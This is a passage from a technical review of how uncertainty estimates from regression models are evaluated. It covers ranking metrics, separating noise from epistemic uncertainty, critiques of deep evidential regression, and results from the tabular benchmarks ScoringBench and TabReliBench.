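Pernot recommends the root-mean-square error without normalisation as the error metric, because its expected curve does not depend on the assumed shape of the error distribution, although the width of the band does. With absolute errors, the expected curve also depends on that shape. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) examines this problem for calibration statistics more generally, and cautions that a simulated reference can give ambiguous results when the error distribution is unknown.

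Rasmussen and colleagues applied the same idea to Spearman correlation, using nine random forests that predicted logP, a measure of how a compound divides between oil and water. The observed correlations were between 0.10 and 0.14. If the predicted standard deviations had been right and the errors Gaussian, the correlations would have been between 0.18 and 0.21, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The predicted standard deviations therefore ranked the errors less well than they should have, but the shortfall was much smaller than a comparison with a perfect correlation of 1 would suggest.

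### Good ranking at the wrong scale

Ordinary ranking metrics don't measure the scale of the uncertainty, which is appropriate if the user only needs a ranking. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* argues that when choosing which molecules to label next, the relative level of uncertainty may matter more than its calibrated value. Leaving out scale is a problem if the user also reads the uncertainty as a margin of error.

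Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, found that their model's uncertainty ranked the errors well but was too small. They trained ten networks to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in Western Canada, and used the disagreement between the networks as the uncertainty. The AUSE was 0.071, so the ranking was close to the oracle's. But the spread of the errors was about twice the predicted spread at ordinary flows, more than four times the predicted spread in the top tenth of predicted flows, and 18 times on the 603 occasions when a river exceeded its highest level in the training data.

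The factor of 18 is partly due to choosing days by their actual flow, which favours days when the model predicted too low a flow. The disagreement between networks also leaves out measurement noise, so some shortfall is expected. Neither explains why the factor doubles across the range of predicted flows. Because the factor varies, multiplying every uncertainty by the same number would not correct it.

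Gallant and Wilson's most useful check was to rank the days by predicted flow instead of estimated uncertainty. The AUSE was only slightly worse. Errors tend to grow with flow, so ranking by predicted flow already captures most of the pattern. A low AUSE is therefore weak evidence for an uncertainty method unless the method also beats a ranking by the prediction itself.

### Three tasks with different winners

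Fishkov and colleagues ran the broadest test of which uncertainty measure to use for ranking. They trained ensembles of ten networks, with each network returning a Gaussian. They computed total risk and its two parts, Bayes risk (aleatoric) and excess risk (epistemic), from the same ensembles under several scoring rules, and applied the measures to three tasks.

The first task was selective prediction on seven image datasets. The networks counted dots in one dataset and estimated the angle of an arrow in another. In the other five, they estimated how many pixels of a street photograph showed a road, a building, the sky, a car or vegetation. The metric was the PRR for squared error with at least half of the images retained. Lower values are better in this paper, which appears to follow the convention above of 0 for the oracle and 1 for random order.

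The second task was out-of-distribution detection, which uses uncertainty to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The networks learned to read a four-digit number from a mosaic of four handwritten digits. In the unfamiliar images, other pictures replaced some or all of the digits. The metric was the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

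The third task was active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses new cases to have labelled. Fishkov and colleagues started with about 200 labelled rows from each of six tabular datasets and used each measure to pick more. They ranked the measures by the NLL of the resulting ensembles and averaged the ranks.

| Measure | Selective prediction (PRR, lower is better) | Unfamiliar images (AUROC, higher is better) | Active learning (average rank, lower is better) |
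| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total risk, CRPS | 0.318 | 0.794 | 16.6 |
| Bayes risk, CRPS | 0.356 | 0.714 | 19.1 |
| Excess risk, CRPS | 0.339 | 0.825 | 17.2 |
| Excess risk, logarithmic | 0.397 | 0.827 | 13.9 |
| Excess risk, quadratic* | 0.523 | 0.816 | 12.6 |

*With a single Gaussian standing in for the ensemble's prediction.

No measure did best on all three tasks. The quadratic excess risk was among the worst for selective prediction but had the best average rank in active learning. Good results on only one of these tasks therefore cannot show that a measure of uncertainty is good in general.

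Total risk does well in selective prediction because a model should abstain wherever its expected error is large, whether that error comes from the Bayes risk or the excess risk. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) reports the same pattern for networks that predict the pressure on vehicle bodies. In its Gaussian-process model, total uncertainty correlated more strongly with the errors than epistemic uncertainty alone did.

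The logarithmic excess risk probably did poorly because it measures disagreement relative to the predicted noise. When the noise is large, the networks can disagree widely without raising this measure much, even though large errors are likely. This matters less when the aim is to find inputs where more data would help.

The choice of scoring rule mattered little for total risk. The PRR was 0.318 under the CRPS, 0.319 under the quadratic score, 0.320 under squared error and 0.323 under the logarithmic score, all within the reported standard deviation of 0.007. The dataset mattered much more, as total risk under the CRPS had a PRR of 0.04 for sky and 0.78 for arrows. Without a probabilistic reference, we cannot tell whether the arrow networks ranked their errors badly or those errors were mostly unpredictable.

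The ranking of the measures also varied by dataset. For roads, the logarithmic excess risk had a PRR of 0.48 and total risk had 0.20, but for vegetation the two were nearly equal.

In the detection experiments, Fishkov and colleagues also replaced just one digit with a letter. The change was easiest to detect from the networks' uncertainty when it was in the first digit and hardest when it was in the last. The first digit can change the target by thousands, while the last can change it by at most nine. An uncertainty in the target's units therefore partly measures how much an unfamiliar feature matters to the answer. That may suit someone who cares about the prediction, but it makes the uncertainty a poor way to detect unfamiliar images regardless of their effect on the prediction.

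The 0.714 for Bayes risk also depends on how the Bayes risk is estimated. It comes from averaging the individual networks' noise estimates. Computing the Bayes risk from the averaged ensemble instead gives 0.777, because this estimate also includes the differences between the networks' predictions.

The active-learning results are the least certain. Random selection had an average rank of 20.5 with a standard deviation of 5.9, so its range overlaps with many of the measures. To avoid picking many similar cases, Fishkov and colleagues drew cases at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the uncertainty. A case with uncertainty 2 is then 2.7 times as likely to be drawn first as a case with uncertainty 1. If both values were ten times larger, it would be about 22,000 times as likely. Some of the differences between measures may therefore come from their numerical scale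 rather than from how they rank the cases.

### When the true density is known

Goring and colleagues tested their volume measures on selective prediction with simulated data. They generated outcomes from a curve with Gaussian noise, a skewed distribution and a mixture with two peaks. For each, they trained ensembles of ten networks on 1,000 cases, tested them on 500, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The models had to predict the most likely value instead of the mean.

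The loss compared the true density at two points:

loss = log p(true mode) − log p(predicted mode)

The loss is zero when the model predicts the mode of the true density p, and it grows as the prediction moves to less likely values. Because the loss does not involve a random outcome, it avoids the problem that makes the oracle unreachable on ordinary data. But it can only be computed when p is known.

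The integrated volume, which covers all probability levels, ranked the predictions better than variance and entropy did on all three processes. The volume at a single level did at least as well as variance and entropy, and better than variance on the data with two peaks.

However, the uncertainty measures also used the true density. The total volume measure includes the distance between the model's distribution and the true one, so it directly reflected the model's error. The variance and entropy measures had the same advantage, so the comparison was fair, but the true density is not available in practical applications.

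Goring and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the most likely ensemble member in place of the true density. The integrated volume then fell behind on the two processes with one peak and kept only a slight lead on the one with two peaks. In a further experiment on active learning, the volume measures performed about as well as variance and entropy, even though only variance and entropy used the true density. That result is therefore somewhat more favourable to the volume measures than it looks.

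## Can the noise part and the ignorance part be checked separately?

A test that compares each prediction with one observed outcome can check a model's total uncertainty, but not how the model divides that total into noise and ignorance.

### Two splits with the same total

Suppose solubility measurements have a noise variance of 1 (mg/L)², and a model's predicted means miss the true solubilities by Gaussian errors with a variance of 4. The gaps between measurements and predictions then have a variance of 5. Two versions of the model make the same predictions and report the same total, but split it differently:

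| Version | Noise variance | Ignorance variance | Measurements inside 90% prediction intervals | True values inside 90% confidence intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overstates noise | 4 | 1 | 90% | 59% |
| Correct split | 1 | 4 | 90% | 90% |

The two predictive distributions are identical, so every scoring rule and calibration measure gives both versions the same result. Only the last column separates them, and on real data nobody knows the true values. A chemist who relied on the first version when deciding whether to pay for more training data would expect the data to remove at most a fifth of the variance, when it could remove up to four fifths.

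Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current methods tend to make this mistake. A network trained on the NLL learns the variance that best fits the gaps between the outcomes and its predictions. If its predicted mean is off by 2 and the noise variance is 1, the best-fitting variance is 1 + 2² = 5. If all members of an ensemble are off by the same 2, their predictions are the same, so the ensemble estimates a noise variance of 5 and no ignorance. The error goes unnoticed because the total is right.

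Their demonstration uses outcomes drawn from the curve sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), with a noise variance of x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve oscillates more than seven times and there is almost no noise. A deep ensemble failed to follow the curve in part of this region. Its noise estimate there was too high and its ignorance estimate was low, even though more data would have helped.

Measurements at nearby inputs can sometimes stand in for repeated measurements at the same input. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods rely on this, treating all outcomes within a small region as draws from one distribution. But this assumes that the true function barely changes within the region, and on the oscillating curve a tester who assumed this would mistake the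 oscillations for noise too.

### Simulating many training sets

A tester who generates the outcomes knows the true function f(x) and noise variance σ²(x). One simulated dataset is still not enough to check the ignorance part, because a model's errors at different inputs are related. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with the line y = ax plus noise. A correct procedure for 95% confidence intervals produces an interval that contains the true slope a for 95% of training sets. When it does, the interval for ax contains the true value at every x. Otherwise, it misses the true value at every x except 0. Coverage of the true values on one test set is therefore either 100% or 0%, even though the procedure is correct.

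They propose to average over training sets at each input instead:

1. Standardise the data and split the inputs into a training set and a test set. Use the same split for every method.
2. Draw new training outcomes from the chosen function and noise level.
3. Train the method and record its prediction interval and confidence interval at each test input, for example at the 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% levels.
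4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times.
5. For each test input, compute the coverage of each type of interval across the repetitions.

For confidence intervals, the coverage at x is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains f(x). For prediction intervals, the tester can calculate the probability that a new outcome falls between the limits l and u, then average it over the repetitions. With Gaussian noise, this probability is Φ((u − f(x))/σ(x)) − Φ((l − f(x))/σ(x)). Calculating it is more precise than drawing test outcomes and counting how many fall inside.

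The summary, which they call a Brier score, is the mean over the n test inputs of the squared gap between coverage and the nominal level:

score = (1/n) Σ (coverage(xᵢ) − (1 − α))²

This score equals the squared error of the average coverage plus the variance of coverage across inputs. Ordinary test-set coverage reflects only the error of the average. The earlier constant-width intervals, which cover about 100% of quiet compounds and 80% of noisy ones, would score 0.01.

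Sluijterman and colleagues applied the protocol to two methods that both assume constant noise. The bootstrap trains each network on a different resample of the data. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and switches off random units at each prediction. In a test where the noise varied with the input, the bootstrap's 90% prediction intervals covered 86% of outcomes on average and dropout's covered 83%, so the bootstrap did better on ordinary coverage. Dropout did better on the per-input score, where lower is better, with 0.005 against the bootstrap's 0.011. Nearly all of dropout's score came from its average shortfall in coverage, while the bootstrap's intervals were too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

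Another test left a gap in the training inputs. Both methods had reasonable test-set coverage at the 80% level, 87% for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout. The bootstrap's confidence intervals widened in the gap, as they should. Dropout's coverage was closer to the target, but its confidence intervals narrowed in the gap and widened where data were plentiful.

### Realism, cost and a flaw in the score

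To make a simulation more realistic, Sluijterman and colleagues based it on the Boston Housing dataset of 506 house prices. They trained a random forest on the real prices and used its predictions as the true function. They then trained a second forest to predict the squared residuals and used its predictions as the variance of the noise, which was Gaussian. They kept the real inputs because inventing plausible new ones would be difficult.

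The resulting function is a sum of steps, which may favour tree-based methods over neural networks. The trees were also only three levels deep. Any pattern in the real prices that the first forest missed became part of the residuals, which the second forest treated as noise. The simulated market is therefore probably noisier and easier to learn than the real one, so it is a weaker test of whether a method can estimate the ignorance part of its uncertainty.

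On these data the 80% intervals scored as follows:

| Method | Prediction intervals | Confidence intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap | 0.034 | 0.147 |
| Dropout | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Dropout scores far better on confidence intervals, but its intervals were more than twice as wide as the bootstrap's. The score penalises intervals that are too wide much less than ones that are too narrow. An infinitely wide interval would have a coverage of 1 everywhere and score (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, slightly better than dropout, while an interval that never contains the true value would score 0.64. The score therefore needs to appear beside the average width, which Sluijterman and colleagues also report.

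With 100 repetitions, even perfect 80% confidence intervals would have an expected score of 0.0016 rather than 0, because the coverage at each input is measured from only 100 trials and varies by chance.

The main practical obstacle is computing time. Repeating a 50-network bootstrap 100 times means training 5,000 networks for one dataset. The repetitions are needed only for testing, but they make the protocol hard to apply to large models. The protocol also evaluates a training method on average over many possible training sets, so it cannot show whether one particular trained model is reliable.

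### Processes with a known density

A tester who lacks the resources to retrain a model can still use artificial data to check part of the split between noise and ignorance. After one training run, the tester can compare the model's noise estimate with the true noise at every input, and its whole predictive distribution with the true one. The ignorance part is harder to judge, because one run gives only one set of errors, and those errors are related to each other.

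Fishkov and colleagues built such a process, in which each outcome comes from a mixture of two Gaussians that depends on a single input. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* to test language models that answer with a number. They trained on 1,200 samples and tested on 600, some of them outside the training range. A model's repeated answers to the same question formed its predictive distribution. They mainly reported RMSE and Spearman correlation on this task, neither of which needs a known density. They could also have reported how far each model's CRPS exceeded the true distribution's, which would remove the noise that makes ordinary scores hard to compare.

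### Measuring the same input twice

Repeated measurements bring some of these advantages to real data. Suppose a model predicts a mean of m for a compound, and two independent measurements give y₁ and y₂. Two simple quantities then separate the noise from the model's error:

- ½(y₁ − y₂)² equals the noise variance on average.
- (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m) equals the squared error of the predicted mean on average, because the noise in the two measurements is independent and cancels.

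For example, if the prediction is 10 mg/L and the measurements are 12.5 and 11.5, the estimates are 0.5 for the noise variance and 3.75 for the squared error. Each estimate is very imprecise for one compound, so testers need to average over many. With 1,000 compounds, Gaussian noise and a true noise variance of 1, the average noise estimate has a standard error of about 0.045. This is easily precise enough to show that the version of the model that reported a noise variance of 4 is wrong.

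The repeats must be independent. Two measurements from one laboratory may share an error in temperature control, for instance, and the second formula would then count that error as the model's. The solubility benchmark SC3 includes independent measurements of the same compound in the same solvent, so it could support this check for the compounds that have them.

Two repeat measurements are enough to estimate a variance, but not the shape of a distribution. Finding out whether the true distribution has one peak or two would require many measurements of the same compound.

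### Many labels for one image

Classification has an advantage here because many people can label the same photograph. If 40 of 50 people label it a cat and 10 label it a dog, the estimated label distribution is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. Because the list of possible labels is finite, these shares describe the whole distribution. They are still estimates, and with 50 people a share of 0.8 has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

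Hofman and colleagues call such datasets first-order data and use them for two checks in *probly*. One tests whether a credal set contains the estimated label distribution. On CIFAR-10H, methods whose sets contained it more often also produced larger sets.

The other check applies to conformal prediction, which for classifiers returns a set of labels. For a given image, the tester adds up the estimated probabilities of the labels in the set and checks whether the total reaches 90%.

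On MiceBone, an image dataset, four conformal methods had marginal coverage of about 90%, as intended, but only 74% to 79% of individual images reached 90% coverage. On a synthetic dataset, marginal coverage was also about 90%, and the share was 61% to 64%. This test is strict, since an image at 89.9% counts as a failure. Errors in the estimated label distributions can also push a borderline image either way.

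Hofman and colleagues treat disagreement among labellers as part of the noise and do not ask whether it comes from an ambiguous image or a labeller's lack of knowledge.

### Why one outcome cannot teach the split

Some methods try to learn the split between noise and ignorance directly, by training a network to output a second-order distribution Q under a loss L(Q, y), where y is the outcome. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any such loss could work as proper scoring rules do for ordinary predictions. The expected loss would have to be lowest when the reported Q matches the learner's actual belief about the true distribution.

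Their definition of expected loss already rules out a strictly proper version. If we draw a distribution from Q and then an outcome from that distribution, the outcome follows the average of all the distributions in Q. The expected loss of any report therefore depends only on this average. Consider two different beliefs about a compound:

- The solubility certainly follows a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 5.
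- The noise variance is 1, and the unknown mean follows a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 4.

Both beliefs average to a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 5, so any given report has the same expected loss under either belief. Therefore, no loss function can make each belief its own unique best report.

Bengs and colleagues also proved that two broad classes of losses are not even proper. For regression, one class contains nearly continuous losses that are always lower for the Q whose mean is closer to the outcome. The other contains losses that can give a spread-out Q a lower penalty than certainty about the correct distribution, both for outcomes near its mean and on average for those farther away. Some losses fall outside both classes. For example, the CRPS of the averaged distribution is proper, but it does not depend on the split.

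Their 2022 paper shows the problem in the simplest case, a coin with an unknown probability of heads. A common loss is computed by drawing probabilities from Q, scoring each against the outcome and averaging the scores. For convex scores such as the Brier score, this loss is lowest when Q puts all its weight on the observed share of heads. Q then shows no uncertainty about the probability of heads, whether the coin was tossed 10 times or 100,000.

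Developers usually add a penalty, with a weight λ, for moving Q away from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues require that uncertainty should not increase on average as data accumulate, that it should fall at some point, and that Q should eventually converge on the truth. They proved that the loss fails these requirements if λ is too small or too large. They did not exclude every value in between, but their simulations show how much depends on λ. They measured the uncertainty of Q by its entropy, with a maximum of 9.97. For a fair coin:

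| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

With λ = 10, the model was as uncertain after 100,000 tosses as it was after 1,000 tosses with λ = 0.1, so the developer's choice of λ had the same effect on its uncertainty as discarding 99% of the data.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning a second-order distribution seems to require a prior, as in Bayesian statistics. Their theorems do not cover Bayesian networks or ordinary ensembles, because these do not minimise a second-order loss. But the argument about averages also applies to testing, so a single outcome per input cannot confirm the split between noise and ignorance that those methods produce.

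### The case of deep evidential regression

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) promised to learn both kinds of uncertainty from a single network, without sampling. Of its four outputs, γ is the predicted mean, while α, β and υ set the noise and ignorance parts through the formulas given earlier. The averaged predictive distribution is a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. This curve has only three parameters, so different outputs can produce exactly the same prediction:

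| α | β | υ | Noise part | Ignorance part | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 4.67 |

The main term of the training loss, the NLL of the t-distribution, is the same for both rows, so only the added penalty, λ|y − γ|(2υ + α), distinguishes them. The penalty decreases as υ decreases, so a network that minimised the loss fully would move υ towards zero and label almost all its uncertainty as ignorance, whatever the data. Bengs and colleagues proved that this loss belongs to their second class of improper losses. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) also calls the method a heuristic rather than an exact way to quantify uncertainty.

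Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential methods with a reference that can be simulated. They train an ordinary network on many fresh training sets of the same size and use the spread of its predictions at an input as the target for the ignorance part. They don't regard this target as the only correct one, because it depends on the network, the loss and the optimiser.

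In their regression test, outcomes were x³ plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 9, for x between −4 and 4. They built the reference from 100 training sets. The evidential networks predicted the mean well, but their ignorance estimates did not match the reference. With a loss averaged over draws from Q, the estimated uncertainty about the mean shrank towards zero as training continued. With a loss on the averaged distribution, as in deep evidential regression, the outputs varied widely across 40 runs that used the same data and differed only in their starting weights. These experiments replaced the original penalty with an entropy penalty, so the results may not hold exactly for the published method.

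The reference also misses errors that all the retrained networks share, because the networks' spread is then small and so is the target for ignorance. The confidence-interval test of Sluijterman and colleagues would detect such errors, because it compares the intervals with the true function.

For networks trained with a penalty, Jürgens and colleagues proved only that some value of λ gives a second-order distribution that differs from the reference at some input. Their result leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could match the reference. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) goes further for classifiers. It gives an explicit formula for the best second-order distribution, which differs from the reference for every λ.

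Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential methods can still detect unfamiliar inputs, because this only requires ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty. But in more recent ImageNet tests by Hofman and colleagues, two evidential classifiers did worse than a single ordinary network at selective prediction and were among the worst methods at detecting unfamiliar images. Those tests did not include deep evidential regression.

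### What several outcomes make possible

The impossibility argument assumes one outcome per input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) instead uses k outcomes per input, called a k-snapshot. It defines the target for a second-order prediction as the mix of true distributions across the inputs that receive that prediction. Checking for a full match requires knowing the true distributions, but k-snapshots are enough to check a weaker version, *k*th-order calibration. This is ordinary calibration when k = 1 and approaches the full match as k grows.

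Measuring each compound twice is enough to distinguish the two beliefs. Suppose a model predicts a noise variance of 1 and an ignorance variance of 4 for each of many compounds. If the prediction is right, two measurements of the same compound should tend to miss the predicted mean in the same direction, and their errors should have a covariance of 4 across the group. If all these compounds instead have a true mean of 10 and a noise variance of 5, the covariance should be zero.

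## What do the present benchmarks test, and do they agree?

Most published comparisons use real data with one outcome per input. For years they usually used a set of about ten tables from the UCI repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Papers on Bayesian neural networks and ensembles typically split each table at random into 90% training and 10% test rows, repeated this up to 20 times, and reported the average RMSE and log-likelihood (the NLL with its sign reversed).

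These tests were quick to run but had little statistical power. The smallest table, on the drag of sailing yachts, has 308 rows, which leaves about 31 for testing. With so few cases, the measured coverage of correct 90% intervals has a standard deviation of more than 5 percentage points. A single outcome 10 standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian prediction adds 50 nats to the total NLL, or 1.6 nats to the average over 31 cases, which is enough to reverse most comparisons. Repeating the split helps less than it seems to, because all the test sets come from the same 308 rows.

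Results also depended on how long each network trained and how carefully researchers tuned its settings. Papers handled both differently, so a new method could score better because of better tuning. The splits were random, so the test rows resembled the training rows, and the tests barely measured how well models estimate uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, where those estimates matter most.

### When the inputs change

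Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) addressed this last weakness in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* They assembled eight datasets in which a model predicts a number from an image and the test images differ systematically from the training images. Common methods were well calibrated without such a shift, but all became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

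Adjusting the intervals on validation data does not prevent this, because the adjustment only corrects for errors of the size seen in validation. Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian and its 90% intervals are exactly right on the validation images. If the intervals keep their width on new images, coverage falls to 73% when the errors are 1.5 times as large, and to 59% when they double. Coverage stays at 90% only if the model widens the intervals by the right amount on the new images, and validation data from the old source cannot show whether it will.

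Neither of the two large tabular benchmarks described below tests this kind of shift, although some of their data would allow it. ScoringBench, for example, includes the Mauna Loa record of atmospheric carbon dioxide but splits the rows at random, so a model can learn from measurements taken both before and after the one it has to predict.

### ScoringBench

Landsgesell and colleagues built ScoringBench because the leading benchmarks for tabular data, TabArena and TALENT, score regression models almost entirely on their point predictions. Much of the recent progress on tabular data comes from tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks like TabPFN. Many of these models return a full predictive distribution, but RMSE measures only the error of the point predictions.

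ScoringBench has 101 regression datasets from four public sources. It uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. Each time, the model is trained on at most 2,400 rows and tested on at most 600. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may favour foundation models, because the benchmark does not measure how much tree-based methods and ordinary networks gain from larger training sets.

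The benchmark removes duplicate datasets mainly by comparing their names, so closely related datasets remain. For example, "cpu_small" and "cpu_act" are versions of the same computer activity dataset with different numbers of features. The 101 datasets therefore provide somewhat less independent evidence than 101 unrelated datasets would.

The scores include the CRPS, energy scores, interval scores at six levels, and versions of the CRPS that give more weight to one tail or to the centre. Landsgesell and colleagues replace the plain NLL with a family of density-based scores that approaches the NLL as one parameter goes to zero. Unlike the NLL, these scores stay finite when a histogram assigns no probability to the outcome. When a model does not produce a histogram itself, they smooth its output before computing the density-based scores, but not before computing the CRPS and energy scores.

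For each score, they average the five folds and then compute each model's mean rank across the datasets. Averaging the folds first is important because folds of the same dataset share most of their training rows, and treating them as separate experiments would exaggerate the evidence. These are some of the CRPS results among 51 models on 8 September 2026:

| Model | Mean rank | Median CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
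| EXAONE Tabular | 8.7 | 0.378 |
| TabPFN-3 | 8.7 | 0.373 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5, fine-tuned on a logarithmic relative of the CRPS | 11.1 | 0.377 |
| TabICLv2 | 14.1 | 0.392 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5, not fine-tuned | 18.2 | 0.378 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5, fine-tuned on the 90% interval score | 19.7 | 0.381 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 22.9 | 0.394 |
| TabICLv2 with conformal adjustment | 32.0 | 0.408 |
| XGBoost, adapted to predict distributions | 39.0 | 0.475 |

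EXAONE Tabular and Real-TabPFN-2.5 without fine-tuning have the same median CRPS, but their mean ranks differ by more than nine places. One reason is that about 20 of the 51 entries are fine-tuned versions of Real-TabPFN-2.5, with very similar scores. A model that drops from just ahead of these versions to just behind them on a dataset loses about 20 places, even if its CRPS barely changes.

### How large a difference counts

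Landsgesell and colleagues use a standard test to decide which differences in mean rank could be due to chance. Two models differ significantly if the gap exceeds

critical difference = q √(M(M + 1) / (6D))

where M is the number of models, D is the number of datasets, and q depends on M and the significance level. For 51 models, 101 datasets and the 5% level, q is about 4.0, so the critical difference is about 8.4 ranks. The test therefore cannot separate TabICLv2 from the two leaders, but it does separate them from Real-TabPFN-2.5 without fine-tuning.

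They also report an effect size, which is meant to show whether a difference is large enough to matter. By this measure, even the gap between EXAONE Tabular and XGBoost is "negligible", although XGBoost's median CRPS is 26% higher. The effect size divides the gap between the medians by the spread of scores across datasets, which is about as large as the scores themselves. It therefore compares the difference between models with the difference between easy and hard datasets, but a user with only one dataset cares about the 26% difference between the models.

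As an alternative to ranks, Landsgesell and colleagues standardise the scores within each dataset and average them, which reflects how far apart the models are. The two methods rank the models almost identically on the CRPS, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is 0.95 for the RMSE but only 0.81 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of the PIT values, so the choice of method matters more for that calibration measure.

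### Rankings that change with the score

Landsgesell and colleagues mainly found that the order of the models depends on the score. TabPFN-2.6, for example, ranks differently on different leaderboards. Scores from the same family, such as energy scores with similar parameters, tend to agree. Classification has this problem too, since an earlier study they cite, by Merkle and Steyvers, found a correlation of only 0.15 between rankings by the Brier score and the log score.

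The score used in training also matters. Fine-tuning Real-TabPFN-2.5 on the 90% interval score made its CRPS slightly worse than no fine-tuning, while fine-tuning on the logarithmic counterpart of the CRPS improved its mean rank by seven places, though the changes in the CRPS itself were tiny. Conformal adjustment did much more damage. It dropped TabICLv2 from a mean rank of 14.1 to 32.0 and did not improve its interval score. Landsgesell and colleagues explain that the model was already trained on an approximation of the CRPS, and that the adjustment compromises the distribution it had learned.

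In September 2026 Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN, ran its newest model through the benchmark's own code, without tuning it on these datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports the best mean CRPS rank, 2.85 among 53 methods. A smaller and faster version came second with 5.76. These ranks are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because the set of entries was different. The comparison with TabPFN-3 is easier to interpret, and TabPFN-3.5 had the lower CRPS on 85 of the 101 datasets.

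The median improvement in CRPS over TabPFN-3 was 1.3%. An otherwise perfect Gaussian forecast has a CRPS about that much worse when its standard deviations are a little over a fifth too small, so a gain of this size can matter to someone who relies on the intervals. But the gain could equally come from better predicted means. Prior Labs ranked the models by the CRPS alone, which cannot separate better means from better estimates of spread.

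### TabReliBench

*TabReliBench* (October 2026) covers classification and regression with the same design, so it allows a direct comparison of the two. It has 160 classification and 81 regression datasets, all from the public repository OpenML. Each dataset is split at random five times, with at most 10,000 rows divided about equally between training and testing. The benchmark pairs the metrics as follows, with the best model by mean rank in brackets:

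| Property | Classification | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point prediction | Accuracy (LimiX-2) | R² (LimiX-2) |
| Proper score | Brier score (TabPFN-3.5) | CRPS (TabPFN-3.5) |
| Marginal calibration | ECE (Causilo) | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of PIT values, marginal coverage (Causilo) |
| Calibration by class or subgroup | Classwise ECE (TabPFN-3.5) | Worst-slab coverage (Causilo) |
| Sharpness | None | Interval width |

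The pairs are not exact equivalents. Classwise ECE checks the probability a model gives to each possible label. Its closest counterpart in regression would check the predicted probability that the outcome is below 5, 10 or 20 mg/L. Worst-slab coverage looks for a region of inputs where the intervals fail, and one could run a similar search on a classifier.

LimiX-2 is the best point predictor in regression, but it returns no predictive distribution, so it does not appear in the other regression rankings. Seven of the nine foundation models that do regression return distributions, and all seven rank ahead of the older methods on the CRPS and on every calibration measure. The older methods are XGBoost, the neural network RealMLP and Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a probabilistic method that adds up many small decision trees.

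The foundation models' 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes without adjustment. Worst-slab coverage was lower than marginal coverage for every model, but only slightly for TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Causilo. BART also came close to 90% in its worst slab, but only because its intervals were much wider and covered more than 90% of outcomes overall. XGBoost had the widest intervals and still covered far fewer than 90% of outcomes.

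On datasets where classification was difficult, calibration was often poor too, but in regression *TabReliBench* found that predictive performance was not a reliable guide to calibration. A likely reason is that a classifier that is almost always right, and almost certain each time, has little room for calibration error, whereas a regression model can have small errors and still be badly calibrated. If its errors are 0.1 mg/L and its stated standard deviation is 0.05 mg/L, its intervals fail just as often as when the errors are 10 mg/L and the stated standard deviation is 5 mg/L. A regression model can also have a low R² because the data are noisy and still describe that noise correctly.

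The attempts to improve reliability had mixed results. Small and moderate ensembles improved accuracy and the proper scores but did not consistently improve calibration. Conformal adjustment helped the foundation models little because their marginal coverage was already close to 90%, and it did not reliably close the gaps between subgroups. This agrees with the ScoringBench result for TabICLv2.

The two benchmarks also agree that foundation models predict distributions better than older methods on small and medium tables. The benchmarks are not fully independent, because both draw heavily on OpenML and limit the number of rows. *TabReliBench* also compared its rankings with those of TabArena, which has only 13 regression datasets. The leading models were largely the same, but several swapped ranks. The swaps could have occurred because developers have tuned their models to TabArena, or because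 the datasets and procedures differ.

### Which metric predicts useful decisions?

When metrics disagree, one way to choose between them is to see which favours the models that lead to better decisions. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for users whose exact costs are unknown. The paper calls a metric decision-aligned if, for some weighting of the possible costs, it always ranks models in the same order as their average utility does.

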